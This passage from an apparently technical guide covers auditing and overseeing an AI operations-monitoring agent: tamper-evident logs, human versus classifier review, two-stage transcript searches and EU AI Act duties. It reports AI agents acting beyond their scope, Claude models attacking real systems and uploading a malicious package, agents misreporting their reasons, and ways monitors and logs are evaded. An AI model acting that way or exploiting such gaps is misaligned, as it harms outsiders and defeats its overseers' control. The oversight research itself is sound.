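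These figures leave out the text the model read. At 2,000 tokens per tool result and about four bytes per token, each run adds 160 kilobytes of new text, or 17 megabytes a day. Saving each full prompt, including the transcript so far, would take about 183 megabytes a day, so it is better to store each piece of text once and refer to it by its fingerprint.

Even the wasteful method would cost under $3 a month at the $0.50 per gigabyte that He and Yu give for sending logs to AWS CloudWatch. At the prices assumed earlier, the model calls for the same runs would cost about $4,100. Logging costs become a constraint for much larger fleets. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a million runs a day, with a thousand records each, would produce half a terabyte daily. Agents that read dashboards as images also need far more space, because a screen that changes can't be fetched again, so the harness has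 to keep the image.

Personal data is a harder problem than cost. Saving the agent's inputs creates a second copy of any customer data in them, and sometimes of a password someone mistakenly typed into the username box. That copy may outlast the original log. The harness should remove passwords and access tokens before it saves anything, and keep the full redacted text in a separate, encrypted store.

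Replacing an email address with its hash gives little protection, because anyone with a list of customers' addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to compute. The same customer still gets the same hash in every record, so an investigator can follow one customer's requests without knowing who the customer is.

An auditor investigating three records shouldn't be able to read the content of the others. Flight Recorder encrypts each record's content with a separate key, so the operator can hand over only the keys for those three. Anyone who has the log can still read every record's hash, time and tool name.

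Separate keys could also let a team delete personal data from a log that nobody may edit. If the team destroys a record's key, the content becomes unreadable, but the hash stays in the chain and every proof still works. In Flight Recorder, however, deleting one record's key achieves nothing, because the system can recalculate it from the key for the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend destroying or replacing the batch key, but by their own formula the system can recalculate that key from a single master key. A team that expects deletion requests would do better to give each record a random key and store the keys separately, where it can delete them one at a time, including from any backups.

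Whether destroying the key counts as deletion under the EU's data protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal, and other laws may require the team to keep the record. Deletion also weakens the evidence, because the remaining hash can be used to prove only that a record existed. Crosby and Wallach's log partly solves this for planned deletions, because the operator can use it to prove that they removed only events covered by an agreed rule, such as those older than a certain date.

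### Missing and false records

Hashes protect only the records that reach the log, and some actions are never recorded. AEGIS misses tool calls made outside the software it monitors. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their design doesn't aim for completeness, and that an operator can leave an event out of a batch undetected. Shah and Kathrotia add that an attacker might steer the agent onto a channel that the harness doesn't record, or flood the harness with events until it drops some.

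The team can find some missing records by comparing the audit log with logs from other systems. For example, the release system keeps its own list of rollbacks and the accounts that started them. If that list contains three rollbacks by the agent's account in May and the audit log contains two, one action bypassed the recorder. This works only if the agent has its own account. The comparison also can't find actions in systems that keep no log, which is another reason to restrict the network addresses the agent can reach.

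To handle flooding, the harness can refuse any action whose record it can't save. An attacker could exploit this rule to prevent a rollback, which is another reason to let the on-call engineer start the runbook by hand.

Special hardware can make a bypass harder. Some processors can run the gateway in a protected area and produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. An outside auditor could then check that the operator hasn't replaced the gateway with a version that skips records. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work, and the check would still depend on the security of the processor's keys.

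A complete log can also be false. An intruder who controls the recorder can invent new entries, and the recorder will chain and sign them like any others. An outside copy of the hash protects only what the recorder wrote before the intrusion. A dishonest operator could falsify records from the start. A customer who distrusts the operator therefore needs both the outside copy and records from systems the operator doesn't run.

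The journal kept by AWS's agent has a similar limit. A hijacked agent can't alter it, but the customer still has to trust AWS. CloudTrail, AWS's general audit log, separately records who sent each request to the agent, when, and from which IP address. An investigator can use it to check whether an operator made a request recorded in the journal, although AWS runs both logs.

### A model's stated reasons

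Many investigators will first read the reasoning steps in a journal like AWS's. Suppose the 200-metric agent wrote on 3 May, "Rolling back because the errors began after release 212." The log proves that the model produced this sentence before the rollback, but not that the timing of the release led it to act. Note 87, about an earlier caching fault, may have had more influence, even though the model never mentioned it.

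Shah and Kathrotia assume that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the harness write every record. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log. They argue that the form of this reasoning varies between providers and versions, that it may expose private information or trade secrets, and that some providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it.

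Leaving the model's reasoning out of the log discards useful leads, though. If the model wrote that customers were losing money, and none of its inputs mentioned money, the investigator has found an invented claim. The team could therefore keep the reasoning where its contract allows, but store it separately from the facts. He and Yu's telemetry design similarly keeps summaries and suspected causes apart from the signed records, notes exactly which records each one came from, and never lets them authorize an action.

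An investigator can test the reason an agent gave for an action by running the model again on the saved inputs with one item removed. Suppose the agent chooses a rollback in 18 of 20 repeats with note 87, and in 5 of 20 without it. The note then strongly influenced the decision, regardless of the reason the agent gave. If removing the note changes nothing, the investigator can try removing a different input.

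This test requires a log of the exact prompt, settings and model version, and the provider must still offer that version. Even then, the result shows only which inputs tend to change the decision, not what happened inside the model when it made the original one.

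## Human review and automated review

The team that runs the 200-metric service still needs the log read and some actions checked before they happen. It can give this work to people, a second model, or both. People tire and tend to agree with a machine's verdict. A second model can read far more and does not tire, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Four kinds of review

| Review | When | What the reviewer decides | In the 200-metric service |
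|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before an action | Whether the action may run | An engineer approves an email to customers |
| Triage | After a report | Whether to fix the problem now, schedule the work or dismiss the finding | The on-call engineer works through the report queue |
| Sampling | Days or weeks later | Whether the agent handled a past run correctly | An engineer rereads ten runs, including some that the agent closed as harmless |
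| Investigation | After harm | What happened, and which other runs have the same fault | The service owner traces the failed payments of 9 June |

Of the four kinds of human review, only approval can prevent an action, but it delays every action it covers. Triage reduces how long real faults last, but the engineer sees only what the agent reports. Sampling can also cover runs in which the agent found nothing or dismissed the alarm. An investigation starts from known harm, so the team can justify spending days on a single run.

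Anthropic's course suggests judging triage by the share of findings that lead to a fix and by the number of repeat incidents. A low share of fixes may mean that the agent is reporting noise or that engineers are dismissing real problems. Rereading a sample of the dismissed findings would show which.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text changed.

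The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

This decline is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Sending people fewer prompts would therefore help less than one might expect from the decline, unless the prompts also became easier to judge.

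Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have added little. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Adding their review would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are safe, so the low rejection rate for prompts does not prove carelessness, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the gap suggests people think harder about a description of the whole task than about one more command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes plan review among the forms of oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting single actions.

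Many users have stopped reviewing what agents do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

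### Would operations staff do better?

The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for an on-call engineer, because the testers had no stake in the code and would not have to repair any damage. An engineer knows the service and has to deal with the outcome, but may be answering a prompt at 3 a.m. Anthropic sells the classifier, and a clearly dangerous command is probably the kind a classifier recognises most easily.

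People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Unwanted actions were also common, which probably kept people alert.

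In another group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of this reflected preference rather than inattention, since 84% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 30% let it post publicly that they were travelling. So even when a model escalates every doubtful action, the result depends on what the person is willing to accept.

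The best evidence about operations staff comes from a Microsoft trial, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Each of 167 security analysts sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's agent, and a control group worked without it. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each queue, one calling a malicious email harmless and one calling a harmless email malicious.

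| Planted error | Analysts who saw the verdict and got the email wrong | Control analysts who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless email, verdict "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious email, verdict "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

The first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second is too large for that. When the agent flagged an email, analysts checked it about as well as they would have without the agent. When the agent called an email harmless, they often accepted that, even though the trial gave four times as many points for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless one.

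Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust a machine's suggestions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. For the 200-metric service, approving a needless rollback would be a commission error, and leaving the payment queue alone on 9 June because the agent had called the alarm harmless would be an omission error.

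Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails an agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. On emails that the agent classified correctly, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute as analysts without it, mainly because they could skip the rest. But analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch those if the agent closed the reports alone.

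People could review a random sample of the alarms a monitoring agent dismissed, with its verdict hidden. They would probably find more of the agent's errors than reviewers who see the verdict, but they would also raise more false alarms. In Bono's study, analysts without an agent's help wrongly marked 35% of harmless emails as malicious, compared with 14% for analysts who saw its verdict.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Engineers could likewise accept wrong reports from a monitoring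 agent with a good record.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres at 17 organisations. Such centres have long had a problem with alert fatigue, in which constant false alarms wear down people's attention. As the interviewees handed more work to language models, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks that colleagues might miss by relying on the model. The interviews are evidence of staff opinion, not of how often such misses happen.

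### How much one person can review

At 2σ, noise alone triggers about 109 diagnoses a day in the 200-metric service. At five minutes each, one engineer would need just over nine hours to read them all, which is longer than a normal working day. At 3σ, the reading would take about half an hour.

The team can instead read a random sample. If a fault is present in a share p of runs, the chance that n randomly chosen runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run, the team needs a sample large enough to bring that figure down to 5%:

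n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault in 1% of runs, n is 299. That is about ten runs a day, or 50 minutes of reading.

But a reviewer can read a faulty run and miss the fault. If they notice only a share d of the faults they read, p becomes p × d in the formula. The next table applies this to catch rates from Anthropic's and Bono's tests.

| Reviewer | Share of faults noticed | Runs to read | Time at five minutes each |
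|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 299 | 25 hours |
| Analyst without the agent's verdict | 83% | 360 | 30 hours |
| Analyst who sees a wrong "not malicious" | 54% | 554 | 46 hours |
| Tester approving commands | 13.6% | 2,202 | 184 hours |

A reviewer who notices 13.6% of faults would have to read 2,202 of a month's 3,270 runs, about two-thirds, to have a 95% chance of noticing the problem. Reading only 299 would reduce that chance to 33%. These catch rates come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide to how well anyone reads an agent's log.

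Random sampling also often misses rare events. If one run in the month does something disastrous, a sample of 299 runs has only a 9% chance of including it. The team should therefore read every run in which the agent changed the live service or contacted anyone outside the company, and sample from the rest.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Software can read every record, and a common design does this in two stages. A filter that uses little compute first flags suspicious records, then a slower, more careful reviewer reads only those.

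Anthropic used this method in 2026 to look for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises' instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. An initial search by AI agents covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and led Anthropic to three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, an outside research organisation that was to investigate. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

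Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security. The first stage searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then read the flagged transcripts. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

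Finding four known incidents is a weak test of the method. Even if they were a random sample of such cases, the true catch rate could be as low as 47%, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The second stage also can't catch incidents that the first stage drops. If the first-stage filter catches 95% of incidents and the second-stage reader catches 90% of those it receives, the search finds 85.5% of all incidents.

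The January incident shows a different weakness, which is that even a good reviewer cannot find an incident in transcripts the search leaves out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. The 200-metric service needs a far smaller search. Ordinary code could check all 3,270 runs each month and flag any with a refused tool call, a change to the live service, or a 3σ alarm that the agent called harmless. A model would read the flagged runs and pass the worrying ones to an engineer. The engineer should also read some unflagged runs, because nothing else would reveal what the filter misses.

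Auto mode's classifier uses two stages as well. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage gives a one-word answer and errs toward blocking. The second reconsiders each blocked action with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%.

It also released some actions that the first stage had been right to block. Across 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

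### What a model reviewer misses

An agent's stated reasoning can mislead a model that reviews its actions. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation. Anthropic later gave the transcript to a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged about 1% of the actions. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the transcript.

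People can make the same mistake. Anthropic reported in July that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. After further tests, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements. When researchers reran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

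Hiding the agent's reasoning can also make a reviewer miss incidents. In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems, then realised that its target was real and wrote about the harm it had caused. The monitor flagged that passage and would probably have missed the incident without it, because the actions alone looked like a normal exercise. The classifier from auto mode, which never sees the agent's reasoning, would have blocked only 7% of that model's actions, compared with 66% for Mythos 5. It makes sense to run one reviewer that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't, and to follow up a warning from either.

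A reviewer similar to the agent may share its misconceptions. Suppose the 200-metric agent gets 100 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, and the reviewing model normally catches 90% of errors. If the two models fail independently, ten wrong diagnoses remain. If half the errors come from a misconception that both models share, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and five of the others, so 55 remain. Using a reviewing model from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text.

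Anthropic has had Claude review documents as well as transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an instance of Mythos 5 checked the company's draft risk report for omissions and misstatements. The instance had access to internal messages, documents and code, and the review took 24 minutes. It began by disclosing its conflict of interest, which was honest, but the conflict could still have distorted the review.

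Code is more reliable than a second model for checking facts that another system records, such as whether a rollback succeeded. The model is more useful for judging whether the evidence supports the diagnosis.

### Should a classifier replace human approval?

Anthropic argues that a classifier is at least as safe as most people's review in practice. Anthropic's Cat Wu, quoted by Willison, said that the risks of prompt injection and data theft with auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". The study of 1,053 testers supports this for obvious dangers.

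Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and because users generally chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

An independent test on operations work gave a very different result. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents carry out 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. They counted how many out-of-scope actions each product's automatic checker approved during the tasks, then counted again in a repeat with the permitted scope added to the request.

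| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | In the repeat, with the scope stated | Permitted actions blocked in the repeat, without and with the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 29%, then 2% |

The checkers usually lacked the rule they needed. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without saying that only the user's own files should be deleted. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approved the action. More capable models did not solve this problem for Codex or Qwen Code.

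The two results are compatible. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous to anyone, but deleting a colleague's files looks routine unless the reviewer knows the rule against it. An engineer on the team may know that rule without being told, an advantage the hired testers lacked. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how much this advantage helps.

A written rule did not always prevent wrong approvals. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised, mostly because the damage seemed small or reversible. Some checkers also lacked necessary facts. For example, a command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job, and a checker can't tell without access to the agent's earlier queries. In a common test procedure with ten model settings, stating the scope and adding tool results cut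 the share of wrongly approved actions from 58% to 2%.

Writing the rules down also changed what the agents attempted. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers took the scope statements from the benchmark's answers, so the rules were complete and correct, which a real team's rules seldom are. Many rules this precise can be written as ordinary code, like the argument checks on the 200-metric service's rollback.

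Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes production changes, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Both can accept that a classifier is better than a person who clicks through every prompt. They disagree about how often people review carefully, which a team can measure for its own staff.

### Making human review careful

Human reviewers should have few decisions to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe because the reviewer is tired by the time a dangerous request arrives. The paper models this fatigue and does not measure it in people. In the 200-metric service, code already decides whether a rollback is permitted, so engineers could review only messages to customers and changes to the alarm limits, which would be perhaps two requests a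 week.

Each request should include the evidence needed to judge it. For a change to an alarm limit, the screen could show the old and new limits, the past incidents that the new limit would have missed, and how to reverse the change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also recommends showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable. The harness should take these facts from the log and the source systems. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more when its output is hard to check, and a written explanation can increase their trust in a wrong answer.

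The reviewer must also be able to refuse. If nobody answers, the harness should treat the silence as a refusal. It should also block other ways of doing the same thing because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents tend to look for another route after a refusal. For example, if an engineer rejects an email to customers, the agent should not be able to post the same text on the public status page. Reviewers also need time to read each proposal, and they need a manual alternative, because an engineer who can end an outage only by approving the agent's proposal has little real choice.

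Reviewers can be given options besides approving or rejecting an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change an action's details before it runs. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. A visible way to stop a run may therefore be more useful to these users than another approval prompt.

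The team can measure its reviewers by copying the design of Anthropic's study. The harness occasionally sends a request that a careful reviewer should refuse, and approving it has no effect. The engineers should know that these tests exist but not when they will come. If they catch 16 of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 94%. The tests also make bad requests more common, so the engineers may be more alert than usual. The team also needs to count wrongly refused requests, because someone who refuses everything would score 100%.

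Model reviewers need the same tests, using cases that their developers have not seen. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding transcripts to test auto mode. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. The team should rerun its tests after every change to the reviewing model or its instructions, and compare the new misses with the old ones.

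If engineers catch only three of 20 planted requests, the approval step causes delay and offers little protection. The team should then redesign the approval requests, enforce a tighter limit in code, or remove the agent's permission to take the action.

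## Ownership, legal duties and outside audit

The company should decide in advance who will take away the agent's permission if engineers approve most of the bad requests planted to test them. It also has to decide who may change the agent and how soon other people must hear about a failure. In the European Union, some of these arrangements are becoming legal duties, but only for a small group of monitoring agents.

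### An owner and a register

Each agent needs one named person who can stop it, pay for repairs and answer questions about it, with a deputy for absences. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute because each reader can assume a colleague will act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It asks for evidence of a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

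Agents keep running after their owners change jobs. If nobody accepts ownership of an agent within two weeks of its owner's departure, the company can automatically restrict the agent's account to read-only access.

A register lists each agent with its owner, purpose, account, model, harness version, permissions and end date. Without one, a company that learns of a flaw in a harness can't tell which of its agents use that harness. People forget to register things, so a script should compare the register each week with the accounts that call a model provider, and report any account without an entry. This check will miss an agent that runs under an engineer's own account, but the agent's spending may still show up on the provider's bill.

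Shah and Kathrotia include a "responsible principal" in every audit record, so that each action can be traced to a person or company. They also describe a national identity system that does this for whole populations of agents. Two public agencies each hold part of the link between an agent and its verified legal owner, and an investigator must get a separate legal order for each agency to identify the owner.

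Most companies have not yet done this groundwork. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), quoted in Wang and colleagues' survey of agents' logs, 21% of companies reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years. The companies assessed their own governance, so the 21% is, if anything, too high.

### A purpose with an end date

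Suppose a manager asks the 200-metric agent to compare how quickly each engineer answers alarms. The data already exists and the request adds one line to the prompt, but the agent would now be monitoring staff as well as software. If the agent has a written purpose, somebody has to approve the request as a change to that purpose.

The end date forces the owner to decide again whether the agent is worth keeping, but only if the agent's account expires on that date. Otherwise the agent will probably run until its provider withdraws the model.

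### Who may change the agent

The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to loosen its limits alone. An engineer woken every night by alarms from the payment queue has a strong reason to widen the queue's control band, while the fault that the wider band will hide is months away. The service owner, who isn't woken by these alarms, is better placed to ask which other alarms the change would silence.

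An engineer can tighten a limit without a second person's approval. In an emergency, an engineer may also have to loosen one alone, so the harness can allow the looser limit for eight hours, notify the owner, and then restore the old value. A team too small to separate the roles can use an approver from another team.

Review should cover the prompt, model version, thresholds, tools, memory settings and harness. Harness upgrades need review because they can affect performance. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which changing the harness around one model changed its success rate on a coding benchmark by more than the gap between the top thirty leaderboard entries.

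The team can test these changes with the same replay of past incidents that it uses to test a wider control band. It should add a healthy week to the replay, run the old and new versions several times each, and compare their diagnoses and attempted actions as well as their alarms.

Vendors also change hosted agents without asking, as AWS did when it added memory and new kinds of action during 2026. The owner should follow the vendor's changelog and keep new abilities off until they pass the same review.

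### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Teams tend to delay reporting bad news until they can explain it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip in Philadelphia and nine more to tell the police. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the nine days. To find such errors sooner, someone has to read every action that reaches an outsider, and do so within a fixed time, such as one working day.

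For the 200-metric service, the owner could hear of an incident within an hour and anyone affected outside the company within 24 hours. The first notice can be three sentences long, covering what happened, what the team has stopped and what it doesn't yet know. A full account can follow within 30 days.

### A one-page mandate

The service's mandate could read as follows.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
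| Owner | The service owner; deputy, the owner of the payment service |
| Purpose | Find and report faults in the online service |
| Outside its purpose | Assessing staff or customers |
| In force | 2 March to 31 August, when the agent's account expires |
| May read | All 200 metrics, release history, and seven days of the service's own logs |
| May change | The report queue, and the order service's release through the rollback runbook |
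| Conditions for a rollback | One of five named metrics above 3σ, within an hour of a release, to the previous release only, once a day |
| Needs approval each time | Any message to customers |
| Must always do | Report every alarm at the script's severity; report missing data |
| Limits | 20 tool calls, $2 and ten minutes a run; $400 a month |
| Memory | None between runs, except a lessons file that engineers approve |
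| Run by | The on-call engineers, any of whom can stop it |
| Limits changed by | The service owner, after a replay test; the head of security approves the owner's own proposals |
| Stopping | No further effects after five minutes; only the owner can restart it |
| Incidents | Owner told within an hour, people affected within 24 hours |
| Records | Audit log kept for 12 months; latest hash sent to the auditors every hour |
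| Outside audit | Before first use and before each renewal |

People writing rules for an agent can easily leave out the "must always do" row, because they think first of what the agent could break. Shah and Kathrotia cite a safety benchmark for coding agents in which neglected duties outnumbered forbidden actions, and off-the-shelf models found at most 49% of the problems. Ordinary code can check the duties in this mandate by matching each of the script's alarms to a report.

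Each row, like each prohibition in the prompt, should name the control that enforces it. Otherwise the running system will gradually stop matching the mandate, and nobody may notice until an audit.

### Which monitoring agents are high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest operating duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the purposes that put a stand-alone system in this class. Of the eight areas it covers, critical infrastructure and employment are the most relevant to monitoring agents.

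The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets two conditions for classifying a monitoring agent in infrastructure as high-risk. The agent must be a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and so prevents injury or damage to property. Its user must also be an organisation that a member state has designated as a critical entity in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The next table applies the draft to some monitoring systems, assuming that a critical entity uses each one.

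| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Protects the building and the people in it |
| Watches traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Predicts the load on a network | No | Improves service only |
| Manages trouble tickets | No | Improves service only |
| Detects unauthorised access | No | Serves cybersecurity only |

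The 200-metric agent meets neither condition if it monitors an ordinary online shop. Among the harder cases, the draft includes systems that detect worn parts if a missed inspection could lead directly to injury, but excludes a predictive maintenance system for roads because it is only one precaution among several. The Commission wants operators to take backup systems into account, so they should ask what would still prevent the harm if the agent failed.

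A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so adding a human approver doesn't take it out of that class. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't either, because the Commission treats linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together.

The European Commission published the guidelines on 19 May 2026 as a draft for consultation. They are the main aid to interpretation, but they are not legally binding, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm points out. In July the EU added a similar limit to the Act itself through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. Under this regulation, a system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as service efficiency or automation, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An operator therefore can't avoid the rules by calling an agent an efficiency tool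 if its mistakes could shut off a town's heating in January.

The employment area covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The manager's request to compare engineers' response times could therefore make an unregulated agent high-risk, even if only its prompt changes.

### What the Act requires, and from when

The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A system in service before the relevant date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Owners of older agents may have to argue about whether a new model or tool was a significant change, and a dated record of reviewed changes will help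 them.

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer uses the system. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use has both sets of duties.

| Article | Who | Duty for a high-risk system |
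|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
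| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

The omnibus did not amend the wording of these five articles. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the deployer's duties in full. Overseers need competence, training, authority and support, so a night-shift engineer who isn't allowed to stop the agent would not qualify. If normal use may present a risk, the deployer must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty under Article 73. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

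The six-month minimum is too short for an agent that may act on older notes. The duty also covers only logs under the company's control, so a customer of a hosted agent should ensure its contract lets it export the logs. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or outside copies, so a log can comply with it even if an auditor cannot tell whether somebody has edited the log.

A company that buys a general operations agent and gives it a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Under the omnibus, the original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the agent's owner should read the terms before changing its purpose.

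If the 200-metric service operates in the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act already requires its provider and deployer, whatever the risk class, to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Since the omnibus, companies no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge. Data protection law also applies to personal data in the logs and to any leak of it.

### Official guidance without legal force

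Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes it as the first governance framework dedicated to agents. The framework recommends bounding risks through design, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls and enabling users to take responsibility. Companies can adopt it voluntarily. The mandate above already covers much of the first three recommendations. The fourth would add to the mandate, because people who read the agent's reports also need to know what the agent can't detect.

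In August 2025 the US agency NIST proposed "overlays", which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue for particular uses of AI, with separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a project to apply existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents. Both projects were set out in concept papers, which placed no duty on private companies. A customer can make such guidance binding by writing it into a contract, which should name the version because early drafts change.

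### An outside audit

An auditor from outside the team can check the mandate in about a week. Before starting, the auditor compares file fingerprints to confirm that the test copy has the same model, prompt, harness and settings as the live agent. The five tests below use the limits of the 200-metric service.

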